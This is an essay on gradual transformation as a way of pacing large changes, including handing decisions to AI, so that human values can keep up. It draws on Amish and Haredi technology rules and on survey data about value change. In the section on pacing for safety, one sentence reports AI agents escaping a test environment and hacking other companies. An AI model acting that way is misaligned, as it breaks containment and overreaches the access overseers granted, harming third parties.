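# Gradual transformation so that human values can keep pace with change

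## What gradual transformation proposes

Gradual transformation, or gradualism, means introducing a large change in stages, slowly enough for people to live through and judge each one. Its supporters propose it for changes so far outside ordinary experience that nobody can evaluate them beforehand, such as a redesigned human mind or a society in which AI systems make most of the decisions. People try one part of the change and find out what it is like before deciding whether to go further, stop or go back.

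Gradual transformation falls between two older approaches to social change, utopianism and Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering". *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, compares the two. Utopians work out the ideal society and aim for it. Since Plato's *Republic*, writers have described perfect societies that look like nightmares to later readers, and Forethought expects today's designs to look just as bad to our descendants. Piecemeal engineering sets aside the ideal and addresses the most urgent problems one at a time. Forethought doubts that this can cope when many huge problems arrive at once and somebody has to rank them. A gradualist may have a destination in mind, as a utopian does, but treats it as a guess that people are free to reject on the way.

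### Why nobody can judge the whole change in advance

Suppose a town council wants an AI system to take over its decisions about road repairs, building permits, the budget and eventually the schools. The council asks a resident to approve the finished arrangement today. She has to judge it by values she formed in a town where neighbours made these decisions, argued about them at meetings and sometimes voted each other out. She may reject an arrangement she would have come to prefer. Or she may approve it because she likes the description, then discover that the description left out everything she would mind.

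The philosopher L. A. Paul gave this difficulty its usual name, transformative experience, in 2014. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such an experience both teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned without it, and alters her core preferences and goals. Paul's standard example is having a first child. Asking the parent afterwards does not neatly settle the matter either, because the experience has partly produced the person who now approves of it. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) points out that the earlier and later selves may differ even in their higher-order preferences (their preferences about what to prefer), and that many parents come to want to have had that very child.

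In *Eutopia is Scary*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), a writer on AI and its risks, worried most that people would mistakenly recoil from a good future. He imagined bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early 21st century. Franklin might well agree that life had improved, but he would still be "amazed, disgusted, and frightened". Yudkowsky expected a good future to affect people alive now in the same way, because it was better, if they arrived "without slow adaptation". He also cautioned that most possible changes make things worse, so a proposal's power to shock is no evidence in its favour.

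He also experimented on himself by setting out to invent a fictional world that was arguably good but offended him as much as possible. One of its customs was a taboo on discussing science in public, so that nobody would spoil a discovery for anyone else. After a while he began to wonder whether abolishing textbooks might really be a good idea. He may have learned something, or he may have been carried away by the fantasy. He reported that resisting it took serious effort, and he suspected that a world which fits one person too well is a trap. This anecdote is about one man's imagination, but it shows how quickly exposure can change a judgment, though not whether the change is for the better.

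Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know beforehand, and their replies also make a good argument for changing in stages. Elizabeth Harman holds that someone who has raised a much younger sibling already has some evidence about parenthood. Amy Kind thinks a person with a strong imagination can scale up from babysitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from work by Zimmerman and Ullman, in which a person who has eaten green and red grapes can make a fair guess about how a yellow one tastes. If these replies are right, how well people can predict an experience depends largely on how similar it is to ones they have had, and each stage helps by giving them a more similar experience from which to guess at the next. The replies are weakest for extreme changes, such as gaining a new sense, because the person has experienced nothing similar.

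The town can learn only so much by asking another town that has already made the change. Sarah Moss argues that statistics about other people's experiences give someone knowledge of her own chances only if she can rule out being an exception. A town with an unusually lively or corrupt council cannot easily rule that out.

### The procedure

Gradual transformation needs a planner to design the stages and choose their order. The planner may be a government, a company or an AI system. In the example, the council is the planner, unless it asks the AI system to schedule its own expansion.

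The planner begins by dividing the change. In the town, the natural unit is the office, so the system takes over road repairs first, then building permits, then the budget, then the schools. If it takes over only the mowing of verges, residents will learn nothing useful for judging the budget step, and ordinary ups and downs will hide any effect it has. If it takes over half the town hall at once, residents will again be approving something they cannot picture. Some changes cannot be divided at all, such as moving a country's traffic to the other side of the road.

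Next the council introduces a single stage, handing over road repairs and leaving everything else with people. If it wants to be able to go back, it also keeps the old records and at least some of the staff who know how to do the work.

People then live with it for as long as it takes to see what they need to see. Residents cannot learn from a mild summer how the system will treat a poor street and a rich one after a hard winter, when it cannot repair both. They also need time to notice slower effects, such as people under thirty not knowing how to complain about a pothole because they have never had anyone to complain to.

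After that, the council asks residents whether this stage was good and whether they accept the next one. They can answer the first question, about road repairs, from experience, but their answer to the second, about building permits, is still a forecast, though it looks less far ahead than the one they had to make at the start. Even the answer from experience needs careful interpretation, because people may have grown used to whatever they have, an effect philosophers call adaptive preference.

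The town then pauses all new changes. This gives the losing side time to make its case and keeps the council from using the contract it has already signed for the next office as a reason to continue. Finally, the town continues, changes the plan or reverses the stage.

The central rule is stepwise approval, under which each stage of the town's automation goes ahead only if the people living in the previous stage accept it. This replaces one long-range judgment with a series of short-range ones. Nobody gives binding consent to the fully automated town at the outset, and the people who make the last decision have lived through every change before it.

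Ordinary love is something like this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how it transforms people little by little. A smile, a coffee or a dinner with a new acquaintance transforms nobody, but decades later the two people have a bond that neither could have imagined, and it has shaped their plans and preferences. They were able to judge each step, but not the sum of the steps. Most people find this reassuring in a good marriage, though they might be less reassured if a third party had planned the sequence.

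### The advocates' reasons

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, set out the most developed version of the case in 2021. He expected explosive economic growth within 50 to 100 years, possibly much sooner, but still hoped that many people would continue to live recognisable lives and change at a pace that never disoriented them. He argued that the moral change people know and trust comes from many people thinking and talking together, refining their norms, making small changes to their own nature, and raising one generation after another. At every stage, they can return to philosophy and psychology for clues about the next step.

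Christiano argued for gradual change without claiming that it is the most enjoyable way to live, and he granted that the best life might involve incomprehensible changes to the mind. His reason for going slowly is that humanity must first decide what the long-run future should contain, and people who transform themselves too quickly may decide badly. So if a technique could make humans much smarter, nobody would have to use it soon. People could still accept relief from hunger and sickness immediately while changing their own characters cautiously and gradually. The plan depends on keeping this deliberation separate from the surrounding competition. He expected capable and trustworthy AI systems to make that easier.

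The argument is weakest in its use of the word "trust". People are familiar with slow moral change because they have experienced almost no other kind, and nobody can compare it with fast moral change under good conditions. Slow change does give people more chances to notice a mistake, which is a real advantage, though a smaller one than a proven record would be.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a more practical argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023. It wrote that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". AGI, artificial general intelligence, meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition lets people experience the benefits and downsides for themselves, gives governments time to regulate and economies time to adjust, and allows people "collectively to figure out what they want while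 the stakes are relatively low". It added that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong, which made planning in a vacuum very difficult.

The argument depends largely on the stakes being low at first. If a town dislikes how an AI system repairs its roads, it has lost little and has learned something before anyone proposes using AI in its schools. But OpenAI expected that a transition which began slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages, as AI sped up its own development. If so, the steps would get larger and people would have less time to judge them, just as mistakes became more serious. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells the systems that people would be getting used to.

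Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, is the hardest case for the procedure. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) contrasts two possibilities: AI might spread as the printing press and the internet did, giving society a chance to adapt, or superintelligence might arrive at a speed humanity has never seen, in which case the usual ways of adapting may fail. Even if change is slow, people may not understand the reasons for it. Suppose a superintelligent planner recommends a stage for reasons that no resident can follow. The town can permit it and watch what happens, or it can refuse and give up every improvement that it cannot understand. Small stages make it safer to permit and watch, but they don't make the reasons easier to understand.

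### Pacing for safety and pacing for values

People give two different reasons for going slowly, often together. Pacing for safety means slowing a change so that engineers, regulators and the public can find its faults and build protections before those faults do serious harm. Pacing for values means slowing it so that people can work out from experience whether they want the change, and what they now care about. Suppose the town's AI system never breaks down, never misreads an instruction and cannot be hacked. Pacing for safety then gives no reason to wait, but pacing for values still does, because the residents would not yet know whether they want to live in a town where nobody needs to attend a meeting.

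OpenAI drew roughly this distinction in a parenthetical remark in 2023, writing that even if solving the technical problems did not require a slowdown, one might be important "to give society enough time to adapt". Adapting, however, covers retraining workers and rewriting laws as well as reconsidering what a good life is. Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* again gave time to adapt as a reason for releasing the company's systems step by step. It also listed "shifts in dominant values and societal norms" among the possible harms of rapid change. The two statements are compatible, but a gradualist needs some way to distinguish shifts in values that people reached by learning from shifts that merely happened to them.

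By 2026 the argument over slowing AI was mostly about safety. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. The letter's reasons for buying time, as reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), are to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. That same month OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden around" new capabilities. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Pachocki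 had already written that a slowdown should allow societal resilience, safety and alignment to keep pace. They did not include values, although the same essay describes deciding what is worth doing as a key long-term role for people.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, came closest to giving both reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", and added more briefly that society needs time for public deliberation about how to use the technology. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected stopping or pausing and asked for enough of a slowdown to get through a dangerous period safely.

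The two reasons call for very different amounts of time. Amodei thought that an extra year or two of research into controlling AI systems could greatly reduce the danger, while Christiano was thinking of generations. The two reasons can also conflict over whether to release a system at all. Engineers can do much of their safety testing in a laboratory, but the public can form a view only of systems it has encountered, so pacing for values tends to favour release. That makes it a convenient argument for companies that want to sell their products. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI restated its approach in 2025, its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, objected that the new account favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Gradual transformation is based on pacing for values, and a planner who adopts it still needs to address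 safety separately before each stage begins.

Critics raise three main objections. Delay withholds benefits from people who need them now; Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Small steps that people accept can also add up to a result they would have refused as a whole, a process known as drift. And whoever slows down alone falls behind competitors. The employees who signed the July letter said that every company and country in the race faces this pressure.

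## How the Amish and other communities decide on new technology

For more than a century, the Amish have decided on devices one at a time, using a procedure something like the imagined town's. They are a North American Protestant group descended from Swiss and German Anabaptists, known to outsiders mostly for plain clothes and horse-drawn buggies. They use some modern technology. In *You hold the whole world in your hand*, the historian Nolt describes an Amish inventor who holds patents and runs a workshop full of modern machinery but refuses to own a cell phone.

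### The rules and who makes them

Each congregation, or district, usually has 20 to 40 households and its own Ordnung, a body of rules about dress, family life and technology that members pass on by word of mouth. Members review and reaffirm the Ordnung twice a year, before communion. All baptised men and women vote. They must agree unanimously, according to Choy (2016) in *Religion and the Family*, an economic study centred on Holmes County, Ohio. The bishop cannot decide for them, but he controls the agenda. Nolt explains that he can slow a change by putting off the vote, or help it along by ignoring a device that is already spreading.

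Most of the deciding happens between these meetings. Somebody starts using a device that the Ordnung does not clearly cover, the neighbours see how it affects the household, and after some months or years the district either accepts it or asks the person to give it up. For instance, a district may forbid telephones in the home without specifying how far away they must be, so one family puts its telephone at the end of the lane and another in the shop next to the house. Members also watch their non-Amish neighbours, who have usually had the device for years. Humanitas' *The Amish are pro-technology* summarises an account by the writer Kevin Kelly, who describes this as judging new things by experience instead of by theory.

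In an Amish district, a few people try a device first, and many of the people who later vote on it have never owned one. This differs usefully from the town's procedure, in which everybody lives with the AI system before judging it and may have grown used to it by then.

The Amish judge a device mainly by what it will do to the community, and less by how useful it is. A car lets each member of a family go off in a different direction. A connection to the electricity grid lets a household plug in any appliance, so a family that connects has already partly decided about every later one. Many Amish will still ride in a car that somebody else owns and drives, or rent a shop with electric lights, because people who have to ask to use something still depend on others. *Amish Technology* (Wetmore, 2007) describes a stricter standard, under which a technology must reinforce Amish values such as humility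 and simplicity as well as conform to them.

The rules also depend on where a technology is used. Schools have little beyond a clock, a stove and a hand pump. Homes have somewhat more, workshops have more still, and a crew on a distant building site may use a wide range of equipment. This lets a district try a technology where it can do the least harm to children and family life.

### The telephone in Lancaster County

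The telephone has gone through this process for longer than almost any other device. Between 1898 and 1912, promoters founded or developed fourteen telephone companies in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, according to *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (Zimmerman Umble, 2003). Some farmers strung their own lines between fence posts, each shared by four to six neighbours, and Amish families installed telephones too.

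Around 1910 the Old Order Amish, the traditional majority, banned the telephone from the home. The ban followed a quarrel that began when two women gossiped about a third on a shared line, and she picked up her own receiver and heard them. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes one of the few written Amish accounts, which says the quarrel came before the church, and the bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones that way, they had better not have them.

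Some members would not give up their telephones, and the church lost a fifth of its people. Old Order Amish today remember the telephone as a principal cause of the division, while the group that left emphasizes a dispute over shunning, the practice of avoiding people whom the church has expelled. Either way, the church withdrew the telephone after members had actually tried it, and doing so was damaging even though people had owned telephones for only about a decade and entrenchment (the growth of habits and investments that make a technology hard to remove) had barely begun.

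The Old Order Mennonites of the same county, who share the Amish's Anabaptist origins, made the opposite choice about telephones. Their bishop, Jonas Martin, preached against owning them, but in 1907 his eldest and most conservative deacon begged him to avoid a split. Martin conceded that lay members could keep their telephones, and only the clergy had to do without. The two communities had nearly the same beliefs and tried the telephone in the same years, but they reached different rulings, largely because the Mennonites cared more about staying together. Both learned from living with the telephone, but they still had to decide how to weigh what they had learned.

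The Amish soon made an exception to their telephone ban. Families put up shared telephone booths at the ends of farm lanes, where a person could call a doctor but was unlikely to chat for long. Businesspeople later moved telephones closer to their shops. Nolt mentions advertisements that list 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning as the best time to call, when the owner stands beside an outdoor phone. According to the sociologist Donald Kraybill, as reported in Peaceful Societies (2007), the Amish object to the telephone in the home because it interrupts family life and lets unwanted callers intrude at any moment. He says they do not consider the telephone itself immoral.

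Cell phones reached the Amish in the early 1990s through building contractors, who worked on sites that had no landlines yet. One man said that because districts already accepted business telephones, cell phones "kind of became 'okay 2.0.'" Manufacturers then added cameras, texting and, especially after 2007, fast internet access. Members who had accepted a telephone were now carrying something much closer to a television, which nearly all Amish forbid. Stepwise approval can miss this kind of change, because people approve a product as it is and its makers keep changing it.

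In 2014 an Amish businessman who had given up his cell phone told young people in Lancaster that individuals cannot consistently make good choices without advice from others, and that a phone in the pocket makes their choices private. If he was right, using smartphones makes the community less able to judge whether to allow them.

Some districts responded by withdrawing the cell phone. By 2015 Nolt had visited places in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania where members had replaced their cell phones with a box that connects a bulky cordless telephone to the wireless network, without texting, video or data. In *How the Amish Let Technology In Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes a similar device from the fieldwork for her book *Virtually Amish*. About 100 construction crews left one settlement every day and needed to call home, but ministers feared that private messages would lead to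 affairs and smartphones to pornography. The settlement's "black-box phone" runs on power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. The crew shares it, and everybody nearby can hear the call.

The ministers hoped that nobody would then need their own cell phone. Yet Ems repeatedly met people who owned one although their church forbade it, including a minister with a smartphone and a Facebook account. She interprets this as members adapting tools to their needs in conversation with family and church. That may be true of the minister, who asked others to hold him to account. But *Tech-savvy Amish*, a review of her book in Anabaptist World, points out that a smartphone is much easier to hide than a car, so a bishop cannot tell whether somebody has put it away. The Amish system works less well for such devices because it relies on neighbours seeing what people do.

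The more common outcome is acceptance with changes, as with power tools. As carpentry became industrial, Amish shops could not compete, and members who took jobs with outside employers would have spent their days away from the community. *We're becoming a bit more Amish*, from the science policy research centre CSPO, explains that the Amish therefore allowed compressed-air sanders, which they design and build themselves. A faster sander does not obviously promote humility, but the Amish seem to have accepted it because losing the shops would have been worse by their own standards.

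### Artificial intelligence on a flip phone

For *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (New York Magazine, May 2026), Erik German visited families in Holmes County. One family belongs to a church that bans smartphones and social media but permits flip phones, electric bicycles and filtered internet access. The father, Daniel Wengerd, is a minister who took part in those decisions, and he had used an AI chatbot to help write his wife a Valentine.

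His relative Lewis Wengerd needed to research an excavating machine when he had no computer nearby. According to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, he used his flip phone, which his church allows, to call OpenAI's phone number for ChatGPT. His church had made a rule about one kind of device, but he could reach the service through a different one.

Few Amish have gone this far. Marcus Yoder, who works at a local Amish and Mennonite heritage centre, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have access to the web and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000, that makes 2,000 people at most. The men German interviewed still keep work technology out of their homes. One of them, aged 19, said he cannot lie in bed asking a chatbot questions because he has no device at home to do it with. But Harrison Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing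 ChatGPT* quotes the owner of a metalworking company with about 30 staff, who told the magazine that with only a fax machine and voicemail "I'd have to shut my doors". His district could still rule against these tools, but doing so would now put about 30 jobs at risk.

### Haredi rules for phones and AI

Haredi Jews, who follow a strict interpretation of Jewish law, also filter technology, but their rabbis play a much larger part. Many Haredim use "kosher" phones, which rabbis approve because they lack or block most internet functions. *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) describes a meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey, in January 2026, where elders of four Hasidic dynasties and other leaders planned a communal fast against AI and discussed how to remove it from schools and homes. They feared pornography and blasphemy, but their deeper objection was that toil makes Torah study holy, and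 a machine that does the interpreting takes that toil away.

These rabbis judged AI mainly by principle, whereas an Amish district would more likely have let a few members use it for a year. A ruling from principle comes sooner, before habits form, but it depends on people accepting the authority behind it. Haredi Judaism has no central body, and other Haredi groups mocked the proposed ban and argued that AI has kosher uses. Louis Keene, a journalist who covers these communities, told Byron that a rabbi's strictness makes no difference if nobody observes the rule. In May the head of the Satmar dynasty warned that even a kosher phone can connect its owner to impurity "in a single moment", and asked his followers to avoid phones that come with AI applications. Approval had evidently not kept up with what phones could do, the same difficulty the Amish had after 2007.

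### What the growth figures show

The Amish are doing very well, judged by population growth and retention. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in 3,285 districts across North America in June 2026, up from about 318,390 people in 2017. The population doubles roughly every 20 years. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of the children join the church as young adults. Almost no outsiders join; researchers at Penn State found only 154 converts over 70 or 80 years.

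Growth on this scale shows that a community can restrict technology for generations and survive. It is much weaker evidence that the restrictions are good, since most of the growth comes from births. Stricter groups have more children. *The Varying Fertilities of the Amish Groups of Holmes County, Ohio* gives 5.76 births per woman for the relatively progressive New Order Amish and 10.42 for the ultraconservative Swartzentruber Amish, some of whom will not speak into a telephone.

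The share of young people who join is better evidence, and it also favours the stricter groups. According to MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, more traditional families lose fewer than 6 percent of their children, while the most progressive lose about half. A supporter of the rules would say that strictness produces a life worth staying for. Kraybill offers the less flattering explanation that the outside world looks distant and intimidating to young people from secluded groups, whereas those from progressive groups already live much like their car-driving neighbours and would have less to adjust to if they left.

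*Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) examines what happened after Amish churches accepted factory work, for which they had once expelled men. By 1993 a third of the men in the Geauga settlement in Ohio worked in factories or the lumber trade, while the share who farmed had fallen from 31 to 17 percent in twenty years. The share of children who left the Amish fell from about 30 percent among those born between 1928 and 1937 to about 5 percent among those born between 1958 and 1967, although many Amish and scholars had expected wage labour to pull the young away. Factory and construction workers were no more likely than farmers to have a child leave.

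So in Geauga the feared rise in people leaving did not follow the move to factory work, at least within a generation. This may not hold everywhere, since an earlier study of Lancaster found that the children of non-farmers were 5.7 times as likely to leave as the children of farmers. And because so much else changed in Geauga over those decades, nobody can say that accepting factory work caused more people to stay.

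### The cost to children and dissenters

Amish children finish school at about 14. In Choy's economic model, this rule and the limits on technology serve parents, who want their grown children to care for them. Both lower the children's wages, so those who stay in the community spend less time working for pay and more time looking after their parents. The threat of disinheritance keeps them from leaving, but it is too weak when the parents are poor, so some communities also shun those who go. Choy backs the model with records from Holmes County, though the same records would fit a community in which most people simply like the life. Ems admires much of what she saw, but lists as drawbacks limited medicine, strictly enforced gender roles and the devastation that shunning can cause. Small offences can matter a great deal. One man told Richland Source that he left at 18 after church elders refused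 to baptise him because he had ridden a bicycle.

The schooling question reached the US Supreme Court in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16 and had fined three fathers who took their children out after the eighth grade. The Court sided with the fathers, holding that the law violated their freedom of religion and threatened the survival of their community. It accepted that Amish children learned a working trade at home. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part. He wanted the courts to hear from the children themselves, because a child who might want to become a pianist or an astronaut would lose the chance. Only one of the children had testified about her own views. The majority answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, so the case did not depend on what the children wanted.

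Defenders of the Amish can also reply that people become members only by choosing baptism, which they do in their late teens or early twenties. Those who decline lose some contact and support but are not shunned. In some communities, teenagers own devices that their parents are not allowed to have. Greksa and Korbin suggest that young people who work among outsiders may be better placed to compare Amish life with life outside, and in Geauga nearly all of them stayed.

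This is a good defence of the technology rules but a poor one of the school rule. Someone who leaves at 20 can buy a smartphone the same day, but she will find it harder to make up the years of school she missed. Members' acceptance counts as a judgment only if the community has left them able to live another way.

### What the procedure depends on

A district is small enough for its members to know one another's households and notice when a device changes them. Its members have also agreed beforehand on how to judge a device. Zimmerman Umble explains that new members learn the Ordnung before they join and promise to submit to it for life, in a spirit of yielding to God and the community that the Amish call Gelassenheit. They can argue about whether a telephone harms family life without first arguing about whether family life matters more than convenience, a question on which residents of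 an ordinary town would disagree.

Members who disagree with a decision can move to another settlement. In Geauga, 14 to 20 percent of adult children in the older age groups had moved to another Amish settlement, some of them probably for a stricter or looser Ordnung. The Amish founded 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026, and church conflict is among the usual reasons for founding one. Unanimous approval is much easier to reach when dissenters can move to a similar community, an option that a national government cannot offer them.

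The Amish also depend on a society that does not follow their rules. They are pacifists, and the United States defends them, whereas Tokugawa Japan, which restricted firearms, had to defend itself. They use outside hospitals, sell to outside customers and buy telephone equipment from outside companies. Their non-Amish neighbours are also the first to try most inventions, when the risk is greatest. If everyone waited for others to try a technology first, nobody would learn how it worked out. The Amish still face competition in the market, as the power tools and the metalworking company show, but a district that chooses badly loses some business and some members and does not risk military defeat.

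### Whether Amish values change

Gradual transformation is supposed to let people revise their values as well as their tools, but the Amish provide much weaker evidence that it helps people revise their values. According to Peaceful Societies' summary of his article, Wetmore concluded that the Amish control technology to protect themselves from the values and distractions of the outside world. The formal discussion of the Ordnung mostly reaffirms custom, and anyone who wants a change has to argue for it.

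Factory work was once a ground for expulsion but became an ordinary job, and some Amish gave up the belief that a good life means a farm. Scarce land was a major reason. A farmer needs 40 to 60 acres, while a factory worker needs only 2 to 4 for his horses, and the settlement had doubled every generation without gaining more farms. The Amish may have learned that farming mattered less than they had thought. They may also have stopped wanting what they could no longer get, which would make this a case of adaptive preference.

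Bigger changes in values have tended to happen when members split from the church. A member who came to doubt Gelassenheit itself after years with a telephone could hardly say so at the communion review, because she had promised to submit before she had a vote. But she could leave, as a fifth of the Lancaster church did around 1910. The group that left has since adopted tractors, electricity and cars, and the Old Order Amish see it as a warning of what happens when worldliness creeps in.

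## How fast people's values change

Amish views of factory work changed over decades, in communities that were trying to keep most other things the same. A planner who wants to change much more has to decide how long to wait between stages. If the waits are too short, people will judge the third stage by values they formed before the first. The pace of a gradual transformation should therefore depend on how quickly values respond to new conditions.

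### Rate and direction

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi made the classic argument for considering the speed of a change separately from its direction. In Tudor England, landlords fenced off open fields and commons, and many turned ploughland into sheep pasture. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land, and the wool supplied a growing industry. But the landlords pulled down houses and left farm labourers without work. From the 1490s to the 1640s the Crown tried to hold enclosure back, but landlords easily evaded its laws, sometimes by ploughing a single furrow across a field of grass.

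Polanyi credited the Crown with using these laws to slow enclosure until people could bear it. Later historians called the laws futile because they did not stop enclosure, but Polanyi thought this missed their purpose. "The rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction", he wrote, and the rate is often the only part that a government can control. Whether enclosure ruined the people it displaced depended on whether they could find other work in time.

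His evidence for this is thin. He concedes that the laws never seem to have seriously obstructed enclosure, and he gives no estimate of the delay they caused. But he is right that a change that eventually benefits a country can still ruin people if it comes faster than they can adjust.

Polanyi was writing mainly about livelihoods. The sociologist William Ogburn had already applied similar reasoning to laws and customs in *Social Change* (1922), where he introduced the term "cultural lag" for the period after material conditions change but before people adapt their customs to them. In one of his examples, factory machines injured American workers for decades before the states passed compensation laws. Until then, injured workers had to sue under rules that courts had made when people worked with simple tools.

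Critics object that lag theories assume society must catch up with technology, never the reverse. People also change technology to suit their values, as the Amish did when they replaced the cell phone with a shared device that cannot send texts. A planner who measures only how far people have caught up assumes that the change is desirable.

### A simple model of the gap

Some arithmetic shows why the rate matters so much. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose we could place conditions and values on the same scale. Conditions move *r* units a year, and each year values close a fraction *k* of the gap between the two. The yearly change in the gap is then

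*r* − *k* × gap

The gap grows as long as conditions move faster than values can follow, and it settles at *r*/*k*, where the two speeds are equal.

With *k* = 0.05, people close 5 percent of the gap each year. If conditions stop changing, the gap halves in about 14 years. If conditions keep moving by 1 unit a year, the gap settles at 20 units, and at 10 units a year it settles at 200. If the planner decides that people cannot sensibly judge a stage when the gap is larger than *G*, conditions must move no faster than *kG* units a year to stay within that limit indefinitely.

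The rate matters even when the total amount of change is fixed. If 100 units of change are spread over a century, values never lag by more than 20 units. If the same change happens in one decade, values move only about 20 units in that time and end up about 80 behind. Even if all change then stopped, the lag would take nearly three more decades to shrink to 20.

In this model, values adjust to conditions but not the reverse, which is the fault Ogburn's critics complained of. The model also assumes that *k* is constant over time, which researchers can check.

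### East Germans after reunification

Germany provides something close to a measurement of *k*, because East Germans switched to a new political and economic system almost overnight in 1990 and have lived under it ever since. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used a large household survey that asked in both 1997 and 2002 whether the state or private forces should be responsible for people's financial security when they are unemployed, ill, old, raising a family or in need of care. They compared the answers of people from the former East and West Germany, allowing for differences in income, age, education and occupation.

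In 1997 East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to want the state to be responsible for people's financial security. The difference was 3 to 11 points for the youngest group, who had known communism only as children and young teenagers, and 21 to 49 points for people born in 1930 or earlier. By 2002 the overall difference had shrunk by 2.3 to 6.9 points. About two thirds of that came from individuals changing their minds, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that if the difference kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear 20 to 40 years after reunification.

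Convergence between East and West slowed after 2002. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) added answers from 2017. The difference on support during illness had fallen from about 18 points in 1997 to 11.3 in 2002, but it was still 9.8 in 2017. In the model, *k* was about 0.09 in the first five years and about 0.01 in the next fifteen, and the later narrowing was not statistically distinguishable from zero. At that later pace, Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated, East and West would need 98 years from 2017 to agree about illness, 144 about old age and 208 about people needing care.

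Views on unemployment converged faster and were on course to match by 2025, again mostly because different people were answering the survey. Between 2002 and 2017 the difference fell by 6.8 points in the full sample, but by only 0.5 points among people who answered in all three years.

Most of the East Germans who would ever change their minds seem to have done so within twelve years. A planner who watched only the early years would have concluded that people were adapting well and scheduled the next stages much too close together.

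West Germans became more favourable to state support on all five questions between 1997 and 2017, and East Germans did so on four of them after 2002. The gap could narrow even as both groups moved away from the West's 1997 position, so East Germans were not simply catching up with the West.

Economists disagree about how much of the original difference communism caused. Becker and co-authors urge more caution in attributing East-West differences to communism. About 3 million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked a powerful state may have been the most likely to leave. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because many of the people who stayed changed their views after reunification. They attribute about a quarter of the difference to money, since the East had become poorer and gained from government transfers.

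The survey also did not include these questions between 1990 and 1997. East Germans may have changed quickly in those years, in which case the figure of 0.09 is too low for the period just after the shock. Or the unemployment that followed reunification may have made them keener on state support than they had been under communism.

Other attitudes changed at different speeds. According to research reviewed in *How to explain the German East–West divide in support of a populist radical right party* (2026), East and West Germans came to agree within about 30 years that democracy is legitimate in general, but East Germans remained less satisfied with the democracy they had. Many of them felt that the country had systematically disadvantaged them. Their dissatisfaction was partly a complaint about conditions, so a planner would be wrong to treat it as mere slowness to adapt.

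### Do adults change their minds?

East Germans lived through an extraordinary upheaval. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, studied how much adults change in more ordinary times. They used the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of American adults between 2006 and 2014, each three times over four years. They examined 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour, from views on abortion to how often people went to bars.

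People often answer the same question differently the second time, and it is hard to tell a real change of mind from a passing mood or a careless reply. Suppose a woman gives different answers in 2008 and 2010. If she has changed her mind, her 2010 answer predicts her 2012 answer better than her 2008 answer does. If her view is settled and her answers vary around it, both earlier answers predict the 2012 one equally well. Kiley and Vaisey estimated how much weight to give the more recent answer. A weight of 0.5 indicates settled views, and a weight closer to 1 indicates lasting change.

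One question was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary, about 129 of them would have repeated the new answer in the third interview by chance, but 147 did. The difference is about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, who appear to have changed their minds for good.

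About 40 percent of the measures showed no lasting change. On most measures, fewer than 1 percent of people changed lastingly over two years, and the figure was never above 5 percent. Even if a different 1 percent changed every two years, only 5 percent would have changed after a decade, and some of them would have moved in opposite directions. On a few questions, including whether other people can be trusted, all signs of lasting change disappeared after age 30.

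Gay rights were the striking exception. Answers to all six questions on the subject changed lastingly, and same-sex marriage was among the clearest cases. Support for legalising marijuana also grew in those years, mainly because younger Americans replaced older ones. Generational replacement raised support for same-sex marriage too, but many people who had already formed an opinion also changed it. Kiley and Vaisey think they did so because the issue was so prominent and political leaders, including President Obama, publicly changed their positions. So adults can revise a moral view within a few years, at least when the issue is widely debated.

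The method does not count a shift as lasting change if everybody moves the same distance in the same direction. A new stage that altered life for everyone might cause such a shift. Errors in recording people's answers also make views look more settled than they are, and four years is a short time to observe a person.

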